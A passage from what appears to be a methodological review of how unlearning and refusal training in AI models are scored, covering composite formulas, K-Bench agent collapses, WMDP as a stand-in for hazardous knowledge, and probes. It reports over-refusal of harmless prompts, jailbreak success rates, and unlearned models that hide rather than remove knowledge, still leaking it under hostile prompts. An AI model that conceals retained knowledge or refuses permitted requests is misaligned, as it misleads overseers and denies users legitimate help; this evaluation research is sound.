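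Scores with the same name also aren't comparable between papers. Cong and colleagues give the same formula for memorization as OpenUnlearning, but their retrained 1B model scores 0.51 to 0.55, depending on the forget set, compared with 0.31 on the leaderboard.

Tang and Khanna use their own composite score. They measure how far each forgetting result has moved from the original model's value towards the retrained model's, cap this progress at 1, and combine it with model utility in a harmonic mean. Because of the cap, going past the retrained model's value doesn't change a method's score. They measure forget quality on a log scale, where their best method's 0.002 counts as about 90% of the way to the ideal.

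They report privacy separately, on a scale where zero is ideal, negative values mean too little forgetting and positive values mean too much. When they added their technique to SimNPO on the 8B model, the composite improved from 0.774 to 0.813, but the model went from forgetting too little (−49) to forgetting too much (+55).

Koh and colleagues multiply the negative logarithm of forget quality by the percentage of model utility lost, so lower scores are better. An untouched model has lost no utility, so it scores a perfect zero, the same as the retrained model. They exclude models with a forget quality below 10⁻¹² to prevent such results. But on the 1% forget set, the untouched models have a forget quality between about 0.001 and 0.014, so they would pass.

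One method, SCN, did benefit from this gap. It penalises only the nouns in the forgotten answers. It has the best composite on the 7B model and the 1% set, at −0.81, even though its forget quality and privacy results are identical to those of the untouched model, which suggests it forgot nothing. The score is negative because its model utility rose by 0.3%. Koh and colleagues point out the same flaw in another method's result on the 10% set, where a small gain in utility also produced the best composite despite very low forget quality.

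## How different formulas treat a broken model: the NeurIPS 2023 competition and later scores

Composite scores differ widely in the value they give a model that unlearning has broken. SemEval's formula gave its highest score to SHA256's near-chance model. The formula used in the earlier NeurIPS 2023 competition would have given such a model a very low score. Of the scores published since then, one would give it zero, another has ranked ineffective unlearning far above the ideal result, and a third replaces the number with a label.

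### The NeurIPS score, step by step

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted its first unlearning competition in 2023. Entrants worked on a classifier that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. They had to write a program that removes the influence of certain people's photographs without damaging the classifier much. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,121 teams took part.

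The organisers ran each program 512 times, because its result depends partly on chance, and compared the 512 unlearned models with 512 models retrained without the photographs. They scored each forgotten photograph in four steps:

1. All 1,024 models classify the photograph, and the organisers record each model's confidence in the correct answer.
2. They search for the rule that best separates the two groups. A rule might label every model above a certain confidence as unlearned, or every model between two values.
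3. They convert the rule's error rates into a number, ε, which is larger when the groups are easier to tell apart.
4. The photograph earns points that halve with every further 0.5 of ε.

If *p* and *q* are the shares of the two groups that the rule gets wrong, and δ is a small constant,

ε = max{ ln((1 − δ − *p*) / *q*), ln((1 − δ − *q*) / *p*) }

Ignoring δ, a rule that is wrong 40% of the time in each group gives an ε of about 0.4, and the photograph earns full points. If the rule is wrong only 10% of the time, ε is 2.2 and the photograph earns a sixteenth of the points. At 1%, it earns 1/512. The average over all forgotten photographs is the forgetting score *F*, and

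final score = *F* × (retain accuracy / retrained model's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy / retrained model's test accuracy)

Retain accuracy is the accuracy on the training photographs that stay, and test accuracy is the accuracy on new ones.

This formula penalises a broken classifier twice. The classifier's confidence in the correct answers would be far from that of the retrained models, so *F* would be low, and both accuracy ratios would also be low. Forgetting too much also lowers *F*. In SemEval, by contrast, the ruined gradient-ascent baseline did well on membership inference.

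General damage lowers a model's score sharply because the forgetting score is multiplied by both ratios. A model that keeps 90% of the retrained model's accuracy on both sets keeps 81% of its forgetting score, and one that keeps half the accuracy on both keeps only 25%. But the formula doesn't correct for chance, so a model that guesses would still keep some of its score. The ratios also have no upper limit, so an entry gains points if it is more accurate than the retrained model.

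Averaging the points can also hide failures within the forget set. Suppose one program achieves an ε of 0.4 on half the photographs and 4.6 on the rest, while another achieves 2.5 on all of them. The average ε is the same, but the first program earns 16 times as many points. Half the people who asked for deletion would still be easy to identify under the first program, and they might prefer the second. The organisers used points because averages of ε are sensitive to noise in the estimates.

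### A pruned winner on forgetting

The entry with the best forgetting score, which the organisers call Sebastian, pruned 99% of the model's weights. Its score also fell more than any other entry's when the organisers multiplied the forgetting scores by the accuracy ratios. The ratios are meant to account for this loss of accuracy, which a ranking by forgetting alone would have hidden.

After pruning, however, Sebastian retrained the model on the remaining photographs, and the entry finished in the top eight on the competition's leaderboard. When the organisers later ran the leading programs on images of handwritten characters, without changing any settings, Sebastian had by far the best final score. A drastic edit followed by enough repair can therefore do well under a formula that gives substantial weight to damage.

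Triantafillou and colleagues also checked whether the ranking depended on how they estimated *F*. Their most thorough version trains 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models for each of 20 repetitions, about 41,000 training runs in total. The ranking by forgetting was stable across several versions that needed less compute, except the one that needed the least. That version, which the competition had used, starts every unlearning run from a single original model, and it underestimated an entry called Fanchuan. Fanchuan adds no random noise, so its results probably stay too close to the one starting model to cover the range of retrained models. Lanyon and colleagues' warning about single starting models applies here too.

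Several leading entries beat established methods, which Triantafillou and colleagues regard as substantial progress. They also point out that the comparison is uneven, because entrants had spent weeks improving their programs against this score, whereas the older methods may have been designed for other purposes. On the handwritten characters, with little or no retuning, only some of the entries were still ahead. One older method, which trains the model on random labels for the forgotten images, did notably well. Part of the entries' lead on the faces therefore probably reflects how well they fitted the score and the dataset.

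This score's use is limited by the compute it requires. Even the lightest version needed 512 retrained models, though unlearning is meant to avoid retraining even once. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that the evaluation only makes sense if its result carries over to later deletion requests, so that nobody has to repeat it for each one.

### Later formulas on the same inputs

Simpler scores combine the drops in accuracy on the forget, test and retain sets after unlearning. The table applies four formulas to invented models. Both capability tests have four options per question, and the original model scores 0.85 on each.

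| Invented model | Forgetting | Each loss | Forgetting minus average loss | Forgetting × two accuracy ratios | Forgetting × chance-corrected accuracy | Forgetting / (loss × loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly untouched | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 10,000 |
| Cautious | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 3,500 |
| Thorough | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 2,250 |
| Broken, now guessing | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0 | 2.8 |

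The first three formulas all rank the thorough model first, but they rank the broken one differently. The difference formula puts it second, above the cautious model. For a given original model, subtracting the average loss gives the same ranking as adding the average accuracy, so a difference has the faults of an arithmetic mean. The ranking also depends on whether the formula subtracts the average of the two losses or their sum, a detail few readers would check. With the sum, the broken model drops to −0.20, in last place.

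A difference, like any other single score, also can't show where an improvement came from. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) presents a method that concentrates unlearning on the words that carry the unwanted information. Its chart shows a score called Unlearning Quality for four versions of unlearning, with the gain from the new method added on top of each bar. The bars don't show how much of each gain comes from better forgetting and how much from less damage.

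The product with two accuracy ratios has the same form as the NeurIPS score, although the real *F* would also have penalized the broken model for forgetting. Correcting accuracy for chance reduces the broken model's score to exactly zero.

In their version of this product, Atil and colleagues also correct the forgetting result when the test for it is multiple-choice. They tested three methods on four language models with a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Two of the 12 results are 0.00, including that of their own method on Llama-3.1-8B. The untouched models score between 0.27 and 0.30 because they already get many of the hazardous questions wrong, so a method that removed nothing would also score about 0.3. The two zeros therefore almost certainly mean that capability fell to the level of guessing, and the product correctly places these models below untouched ones. But most of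 the other results are only slightly above the untouched models' scores, and a reader who measures from zero would greatly overestimate how much the methods removed.

### A ratio that rewards doing nothing

The last column of the table ranks the four models in reverse order of how much they forgot. Because the formula divides by two losses, the score grows without limit as either loss approaches zero, so a method can score very high by barely changing the model. The score also depends on the units, and using percentages instead of fractions lowers the nearly untouched model's score from 10,000 to 100.

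*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* introduced this ratio in 2025 as the Unlearning Effectiveness Score. A grokked model is one whose training continued long after it had memorised its training data, until its accuracy on new data suddenly improved. The paper compares such models with ones whose training stopped early. The table gives some of its results on photographs of house numbers, in percent. The retrained model's score is calculated from the published accuracies.

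| Method and starting model | Share to forget | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Retain accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, stopped early | 15% | 91.4 → 98.8 | 89.6 → 99.2 | 100 → 99.994 | 128 |
| Fine-tuning, grokked | 15% | 100 → 90.6 | 92.8 → 99.3 | 100 → 99.996 | −362 |
| Fine-tuning, grokked | 30% | 100 → 89.0 | 92.8 → 92.1 | 100 → 99.997 | 5,514 |
| Gradient ascent, grokked | 15% | 100 → 6.4 | 92.8 → 48.3 | 100 → 48.5 | 0.041 |
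| Retrained reference, compared with grokked | 15% | 100 → 84.0 | 92.8 → 84.6 | 100 → 86.6 | 0.15 |

In the first row, the model recognised more of the images it was meant to forget after unlearning than before. Its test accuracy also rose, so both parts of the ratio are negative and the score is positive. In the second row, the model forgot some of the images and its test accuracy improved. Both changes are desirable, but the improvement in accuracy makes the score negative. The paper concludes that grokked models do better on every metric, although its own ratio gives the opposite result for these two.

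The score of 5,514 depends almost entirely on a loss of 0.003 percentage points in retain accuracy, or three images in 100,000. A loss of six images in 100,000 would have halved the score.

Even the retrained reference scores only 0.15. It still recognises 84% of the forgotten images, because it has learned from other photographs what the digits look like. Gradient ascent made the model forget far more of them and also halved its accuracy on everything else, so its low score on the ratio is justified. But that score is within a factor of four of the ideal, while an almost unchanged model scores tens of thousands of times more than the ideal.

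### K-Bench gives no number for a collapse

Another approach is to keep broken models out of the ranking. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning on language models that work as agents. The agent alternates written reasoning with calls to tools, such as a database search, and must finish with an answer in a set format. The model has to forget personal details of invented people. A query counts as a leak if the detail appears anywhere in the agent's output, including its reasoning and the results its tools return.

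The K-Score is a product of three terms:

K-Score = (1 − leak rate) × (1 − change on retained people) × (1 − added failure rate)

The middle term measures how much unlearning raised or lowered the agent's disclosure of details it was allowed to keep. The last term counts how many more runs the agent failed to finish properly than the untouched agent did. If at least half of the runs fail on either the forget queries or the retain queries, the method gets the label "terminal agent collapse" instead of a score.

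The main leaderboard covers 20 published methods on three models, with the details stored in the model's weights. Of the 60 results, 32 are collapses, and half of these had a failure rate of 100%.

| Model | Methods that collapsed | Untouched agent's score | Best method and its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 20 | 0.210 | FLAT, 0.763 |
| Mistral-7B | 11 of 20 | 0.486 | RMU, 0.726 |
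| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 of 20 | 0.231 | LoKU, 0.743 |

A score based only on forgetting would count many of these collapses as successes, because an agent that produces no usable output rarely reveals anything. Yu and colleagues show this most clearly in a control experiment without unlearning. They put the personal details in the prompt or a database and gave the Llama agent extra training on questions about other people. The agent then broke off on 92.8% of queries because it no longer followed the required format. The measured leak rate was zero, compared with 22% to 86% for the same agent without the extra training.

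Real unlearning methods can produce the same illusion. On Llama, an "I don't know" method called IDK reduced the leak rate, which includes partial disclosures, from 0.769 to 0.068, nearly matching the retrained reference's 0.067. But 98% of the agent's runs failed. When the researchers asked the model directly, with four answers to choose from, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 11% for the retrained reference. The model therefore still had the knowledge, but the agent could no longer use it.

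The K-Score would have handled these cases inconsistently. Gradient ascent made every run fail on both Llama and Mistral, and the leak rate was zero on both, yet its K-Score is 0.093 on Llama and zero on Mistral. The untouched Llama agent already failed in nearly half of its runs in that test, so total failure added only about 54 percentage points. Using a label instead avoids treating this difference in scores as meaningful.

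The label has its own weakness, because its 50% threshold ignores how often the agent failed before unlearning. On the leaderboard, the untouched Llama agent fails on 50.5% of queries and escapes the label only because the rule exempts it. A method called LLMU added 2.5 points to that rate and counts as a collapse. In a separate comparison, even Llama's retrained reference, which represents the ideal result, failed in 63% of its runs, so the rule would label it a collapse too. Yu and colleagues advise considering the added failures alongside the label. By that measure, two of the 16 Llama collapses are marginal.

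"Collapse" also has a narrow meaning here, because an agent can fail by giving a coherent answer in the wrong format, and that answer may still contain the secret. The methods were designed for ordinary question answering, and Yu and colleagues did not retrain the models to work as agents afterwards. They had to adapt many of the methods and ran each combination once. The 32 collapses are therefore good evidence that these methods transfer badly to agents, but not that they would ruin an ordinary chatbot.

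The paper's second ranking excludes any method that keeps less than 80% of the untouched agent's correct answers about retained people, adds more than 20 percentage points of failures, or gets the collapse label. It ranks the rest by leak suppression alone. On Llama this removes FLAT, which kept 73% of the answers, and leaves only ELM, which had the lowest K-Score of the four Llama methods that received one. The 80% minimum doesn't change the leaders on the other two models. When the researchers lowered the minimum to 60%, FLAT passed.

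### What to do with the missing scores

A label keeps collapsed agents out of the ranking for one model, but anyone summarising a method across several models still has to decide how to count those agents. Yu and colleagues advise against comparing K-Scores across models and publish no cross-model average. The table shows what could happen if a reader calculated one anyway.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Average without collapses | Average with collapses as zero |
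|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | 0.763 | collapse | collapse | 0.763 | 0.254 |
| LoKU | collapse | collapse | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.248 |
| RMU | collapse | 0.726 | 0.530 | 0.628 | 0.419 |
| SKU | 0.374 | 0.385 | 0.519 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| ELM | 0.300 | 0.266 | 0.708 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

When the average leaves out collapsed runs, FLAT scores highest of all 20 methods, even though it broke two of the three agents. When collapses count as zero, FLAT drops to seventh, and the top two places go to SKU and ELM, the only methods that never caused a collapse.

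Researchers running clinical trials face the same choice when patients die before a planned measurement. Suppose a trial tests how far patients can walk after a year, and each group has 100 patients, half of whom could walk 400 metres and half 200. A drug that does nothing for walking but kills 30 of the weaker patients would raise the average among survivors from 300 to 343 metres.

The International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and industry jointly write guidelines for drug trials, addressed such cases in a 2019 addendum, ICH E9(R1). The addendum defines an "intercurrent event" as something that happens after treatment starts and either prevents a measurement or changes its meaning. It describes five strategies for handling these events, and the last column of the table applies them to collapsed agents.

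| Strategy | Patient who dies | Agent that collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the later measurement regardless, which is impossible after a death | Use the measured leak rate, which is often close to zero |
| Composite variable | Make death part of the outcome, for example as the worst result | Count the collapse as a failure or as zero |
| While on treatment | Use the measurements made before the death | Use only the runs that the agent finished |
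| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if the patient had not died | Test the model's knowledge without the agent |
| Principal stratum | Compare patients who would survive on either treatment | Compare queries that the agent completes both before and after unlearning |

The first row shows the important difference. Trialists have to notice the problem when a patient dies, because there is no walking distance to record, whereas a collapsed agent still has a leak rate that looks excellent. An evaluator who simply reports that rate has chosen the treatment policy strategy, perhaps without realising it.

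How unfinished runs are counted affects K-Bench's results even before any unlearning. With the details in its weights, the unmodified Llama agent revealed them in its final answer on 15.2% of queries if unfinished runs count as leak-free, and on 23.7% if only runs with a final answer are counted.

ICH E9(R1) asks investigators to choose a strategy for each kind of event when they plan the trial, because each strategy answers a different question. A company that wants to deploy an agent needs the composite variable strategy, because it can't use a collapsed agent, whatever the model has forgotten. The hypothetical strategy is more relevant to someone who has asked for their data to be deleted. In trials, this strategy often depends on assumptions that nobody can check, but with a language model it may require only a different test. The multiple-choice questions showed that the IDK model still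 contained the personal details, and a developer who repaired the agent could make it output them again.

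## When the test for harm is only a stand-in: WMDP and the checks on unlearning metrics

In K-Bench, the leak rate was a poor stand-in for the information in the model, because an agent could have a leak rate near zero while its underlying model retained the personal details. Most harm-removal components are also stand-ins. Evaluators can't let people try to build a weapon with a model's help and count how many succeed, so they count wrong answers on a test instead.

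### Stand-in measures in trials

Clinical researchers call such a measure a surrogate endpoint. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, define it as a measurement that replaces the outcome patients care about, such as survival, and is expected to predict the treatment's effect on that outcome. For example, blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and tumour size for survival. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller, but a drug can improve the surrogate and still harm patients. Some drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a surrogate for death from heart disease, increased deaths. Regulators approved rosiglitazone, the drug in DREAM, because it lowered blood glucose, and later evidence linked it to heart failure and heart attacks.

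A composite outcome that includes a surrogate can mislead in the same way as the surrogate alone. The BELLINI trial tested venetoclax in patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Its main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer gets worse or the patient dies. Venetoclax improved this composite, but more patients died. The investigators had also recorded survival separately, so they discovered the harm and ended the trial early.

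Manyara and colleagues cite an audit of trials published between 2008 and 2010, in which 30 of 106 composite endpoints (28%) included a surrogate. *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials* found that 93% of composites in more recent intensive care trials included components that were not important to patients. That category is broader, since a component can be unimportant to patients without being a surrogate.

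AI scores have the same weakness, whatever the formula. Suppose that unlearning removed 90% of the harm, as measured by a test, and the model kept 80% of its capability. The harmonic mean is 0.85. If the true reduction in harm is only 30%, the score should be 0.44. Setting a minimum for capability wouldn't reveal the error, because the error is in the harm measurement.

Validating a surrogate takes two kinds of evidence. Patients with better surrogate results should have better outcomes, and treatments that improve the surrogate more should also improve the outcome more. The second kind is harder to get because it requires many trials. In a review of cancer surrogates that Manyara and colleagues cite, the correlation between treatments' effects on the surrogate and their effects on the outcome was 0.85 or higher for only 23% of surrogates, and 0.7 or lower for 52%.

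A surrogate may also be valid for one treatment but not for another that works differently. A low test score is good evidence that a model lacks knowledge if it never learned the material, but much weaker evidence after unlearning, when developers have trained the model to do badly on that material.

### WMDP and what a fall to chance shows

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the usual stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) with 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, later reduced to 3,668. The questions leave out the most sensitive facts because those could help attackers, and cover knowledge that leads to those facts, is closely related to them or forms part of them. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They don't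 claim that a model with a high score is dangerous, because it may be unable to put the facts together.

Researchers usually report WMDP next to MMLU. The table shows some of the original results in percent, where the expected score from guessing is 25%. CUT, the paper's own method, was a forerunner of RMU. MT-Bench rates a model's conversation from 1 to 10.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
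|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Zephyr-7B after LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

CUT reduced both WMDP scores to near chance with little apparent loss of capability. LLMU lowered them only a little and left the model unable to hold a conversation, with the lowest possible MT-Bench rating. But that model kept 77% of its MMLU accuracy, so it would have passed SemEval's 75% floor.

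The MMLU average also hides damage from CUT. Accuracy fell sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a 25-point fall in each of two would lower the average by less than one point.

Li and colleagues checked WMDP as a stand-in for harm by privately testing models on 122 biology questions they had removed because the content was too sensitive to publish. Accuracy was similar to that on the public biology questions, both before and after CUT, so the public questions seem to represent the sensitive ones well. But the check covered only one method and two models. The private test was also multiple-choice, so it can't show whether multiple-choice accuracy represents what a model could tell an attacker.

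A fall to chance shows that the model no longer favours the right letter when it gets a question in this format. For many purposes that is already more than it should show. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled cyber questions not to be dangerous. A model that lost only the dangerous knowledge would still get some of those right. For Gemma 2 9B, which started at 58%, the expected result is

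(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 0.30

and it rises to 0.37 if the model can answer all the harmless questions. The same calculation gives about 28% for Zephyr. CUT's 24.9% is slightly below that, which suggests that some harmless knowledge went too.

Many of the cyber questions also have little to do with the documents that researchers use as the forget set. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) searched these documents for keywords from the correct answers and found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions. They read five of the cyber matches and found only one document that taught anything relevant to its question. In another case, the answer contained the word "special" and the document, on a different subject, contained "specially". One question asks for the output of a short program, which a model has to work out rather than remember.

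Hu and colleagues estimate that the documents teach the answers to 10% to 15% of the cyber questions. Five examples are far too few to support that estimate, which they also use to explain why their own method lowered cyber accuracy by only 3 to 5 points. Their broader conclusion is still sound. WMDP-Cyber measures ability in a field, and a score can fall because the model lost knowledge or because its reasoning about the whole field was disrupted. A model retrained without the documents would probably score well above chance (25%), so a drop to chance would be too large under the strict definition of unlearning.

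*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats WMDP accuracy as more than a stand-in, describing it as reflecting whether a model "has truly forgotten" the knowledge. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines biology and cyber accuracy into one figure, the square root of the average of their squares, so the harm-removal component is itself a composite. On this measure, Zephyr would score 55% before unlearning. If a method reduced biology accuracy to chance and left cyber accuracy unchanged, the score would fall to 35%, two thirds of the way to chance.

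The newest results also show that the effect of unlearning depends heavily on the model. In Atil and colleagues' tests, RMU improved the composite score on Mistral-7B from 0.28 to 0.40, but by no more than 0.01 on Llama, Qwen and Olmo models of similar size. Zephyr, on which RMU's forerunner did well, is a version of Mistral-7B. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), published in November, reports lower WMDP accuracy than RMU with slightly higher MMLU accuracy, but again on Zephyr and the even smaller Phi-1.5B. Neither result is good evidence about the much larger models now in use.

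### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics for forgetting on models whose knowledge they controlled. They trained 30 small language models on TOFU's facts about 20 invented authors, presented in different ways, such as biographies or reworded questions. They trained another 30 on similar material without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher knowledge score to a model from the first group than to one from the second, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

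The robustness tests used about 400 unlearned models. In one, the researchers trained each unlearned model on the forget set again and compared it with a retrained reference model that received the same training. If the unlearned model's score rises faster, some of the knowledge was probably still there. In the other, they compressed the model by storing each weight in only 4 bits. Compression adds no information, so a metric that reports more knowledge afterwards must have missed it before. The two results are

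further training = min(rise in reference model / rise in unlearned model, 1)

compression = min(score before / score after, 1)

(The paper's formula for compression has before and after the other way round, apparently by mistake, since that would reward a rise.)

Dorna and colleagues take the harmonic mean of these two results, then the harmonic mean of that and faithfulness, so the metrics are themselves ranked by a composite score. The last two columns of the table show this score recalculated, first with arithmetic means and then with the original harmonic means after rescaling faithfulness so that 0.5 counts as zero. ROUGE measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. The last four rows are membership inference metrics.

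| Metric | Faithfulness | Compression | Further training | Published score | Arithmetic means | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Probability, reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
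| ROUGE, reworded | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| ROUGE, leading prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| MinK | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| MinK++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

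Extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer the model has to see before it can complete the rest, ranks first under every formula and also when each metric is judged only by its worst result. The order below it is much less stable. Truth ratio is third in the published ranking but eleventh by worst result, because it scores 0.43 for further training. The probability of a reworded answer is fourth in the published ranking but last after the chance correction, just behind MinK++.

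That correction matters because the published score can still reward a metric that always gives the same value. Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to prevent this, since such a metric would be perfectly robust but completely uninformative. But its faithfulness would be 0.5, not zero, so its published score would be 0.67, which is better than MinK++ and about level with MinK and LOSS.

The top four metrics in this ranking became the memorization component of OpenUnlearning's leaderboard. The published scores for third to sixth place differ by only about 0.01. With arithmetic means or the chance correction, the ROUGE score for reworded questions would have taken the place of the probability of a reworded answer in the top four.

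Sampling error alone could change the order too. With 30 models in each group, an AUC of 0.92 has a margin of error of about ±0.07. The robustness tests also leave out models that a metric scores as not yet unlearned, so each metric is tested on a somewhat different set of models.

The individual results are more useful than the ranking. Membership inference metrics separate the two groups of models well, but their results often change after compression. Even for extraction strength, the best of the 12 metrics, a result of 0.68 for further training means the unlearned models' scores typically rose about one and a half times as much as the reference model's. It therefore still passed models that had probably kept some of the knowledge.

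Faithfulness is also limited because none of the 60 models in that test had learned the facts and then been through unlearning. They had either learned the facts or never seen them, so a high AUC doesn't show that a metric can tell removal from suppression. This is like validating a surrogate for one treatment and using it for another. The 12 metrics also don't include multiple-choice accuracy, the measure WMDP uses.

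### What stays inside the model

Researchers can look for suppressed knowledge with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from the model's internal activity. When Li and colleagues tried this in 2024 on a model treated with CUT, their probes scored only slightly above chance on WMDP questions. The researchers took this as evidence that CUT had not merely hidden the knowledge.

Later work casts doubt on that conclusion. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) used probes that write out an answer instead of choosing among four. Across several unlearning methods on TOFU, WMDP and a third benchmark, the models' internal activity still contained much of the sensitive information, and the models had mainly stopped outputting it. According to the paper, a model can fail every multiple-choice question while a probe can still read the answers from its internal activity. *Multilingual Unlearning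 in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern by comparing models before and after unlearning. Their internal activity was almost the same for the first two thirds of the layers and diverged only near the output.

A probe can also find information that unlearning was never supposed to remove. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested image classifiers that had to forget a whole class of object. The table gives their percentage accuracy on the forgotten class for two photograph datasets, one with 10 classes and one with 100.

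| Model | Output, 10 classes | Probe, 10 classes | Output, 100 classes | Probe, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Retrained reference | 0 | 77.4 | 0 | 85.2 |
| Random labels | 0 | 92.5 | 0 | 79.0 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 74.8 | 0.2 | 72.4 |
| SVD | 0 | 61.8 | 0 | 67.0 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that current methods often leave information about the forgotten class in place, and the result for random labels on 10 classes supports this. But a probe recognises the forgotten class 77% of the time even in the reference model, which was retrained without that class. The features a classifier learns from pictures of other animals are enough for the probe to tell cats apart once it has been trained on some labelled cats. On 10 classes, SCRUB left no more information than the reference contains, and SVD removed too much. On 100 classes, all three methods scored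 below the reference.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows how easy it is to overlook this. It lists four methods whose accuracy is almost zero at the output but 70% to 83% with a probe, and labels each one "probe recoverable". Three of the four probe accuracies are below the 77% that Gao and colleagues' retrained model reached on the same photographs, though the two experiments may differ in other ways. The paper does call probing a sanity check and not a complete account.

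Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, avoid part of the problem by testing their probe on memorized passages that were not used to train it. The probe detected memorization in every language model they tried, and none of five published unlearning objectives removed the trace. The probe detects that a model memorized a passage but may not reveal what the passage says. Like the privacy scores in OpenUnlearning, this trace matters more after a deletion request than when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge.

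A clean probe result is not conclusive either. *Compared to What?* (2026), from November, compares unlearned models with a model that never learned the facts. On both language models it tested, a probe could read no more of the facts after unlearning with NPO than it could from the untaught model. But the unlearned models relearned the facts much faster than the untaught model, so they had kept something. They also gave the correct answers far lower probabilities than the untaught model did, so by that standard they had forgotten too much. The paper also reports that two bugs in its earlier test code had gone unnoticed and had changed every result based on the models' behaviour.

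These results are good evidence that supposedly forgotten knowledge often persists and can return. They don't show that it always does, and Dorna and colleagues found no clear pattern in their own probing tests.

### When suppressed output may be enough

Many companies keep a model's weights private and offer access only through an interface. Li and colleagues had this case in mind when they chose to measure the model's answers. An attacker who can only send prompts and read replies can't attach a probe, so knowledge that never reaches the output does no harm. Li and colleagues also propose giving approved users, such as virologists, the original model. The developer would therefore keep that model with all its knowledge, so traces left in the public version would add little risk.

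This is a reasonable defence of output tests, but it holds only if the output stays suppressed whatever users do, and ordinary test questions can't establish that. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, found that models with near-perfect forget quality on ordinary questions still revealed much of the information in response to hostile prompts. Some companies also let customers train a model further through the interface, so fast relearning can be a risk even when the weights stay secret. The defence no longer applies if a developer publishes the weights, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT doesn't prevent relearning in open models.

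A developer who relies on suppression should therefore say that the intervention suppresses answers, not that it removes knowledge. The report has to state who will have access to the model, whether they can train it further, and whether the tests included hostile prompts. It also needs the score that a model without the knowledge would get, or an estimate if nobody can train such a model. For CUT on Zephyr, an accurate claim would be that cyber accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell from 43% to 25%, and that losing only the dangerous knowledge would have left it at about 28%.

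## Refusal training: harmful answers against needless refusals

Evaluators of refusal training measure harmful compliance on harmful requests and over-refusal on harmless ones. The balanced score combines the two results:

(% of harmful requests refused + % of harmless requests answered) / 2

A perfect model scores 100. A model that refuses everything scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50, and a model that refuses nothing scores (0 + 100) / 2 = 50. Any other model that refuses the same share of harmful and harmless requests also scores 50, because its refusals have nothing to do with harm. This is an advantage over SemEval's formula, since a useless model can't score near 100. But you can't tell from the score which error a model makes. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and no harmless ones scores 80, the same as a model that refuses every harmful request and 40% of harmless ones.

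### Averaging attacks and refusals

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of training a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. Their trade-off score is the average of two error rates, the share of attacks that succeed and the share of harmless prompts refused. It is in effect one minus the balanced score, so lower is better. The table gives some results for Llama-3-8B in percent, and adds a version of the score that puts 90% of the weight on attacks.

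| Defence | Attack success | Over-refusal | Equal weights | 90% on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 40.3 | 27.0 | 16.4 |
| NPO | 2.6 | 89.8 | 46.2 | 11.3 |
| DPO | 5.2 | 55.9 | 30.5 | 10.3 |
| RB | 5.5 | 76.0 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
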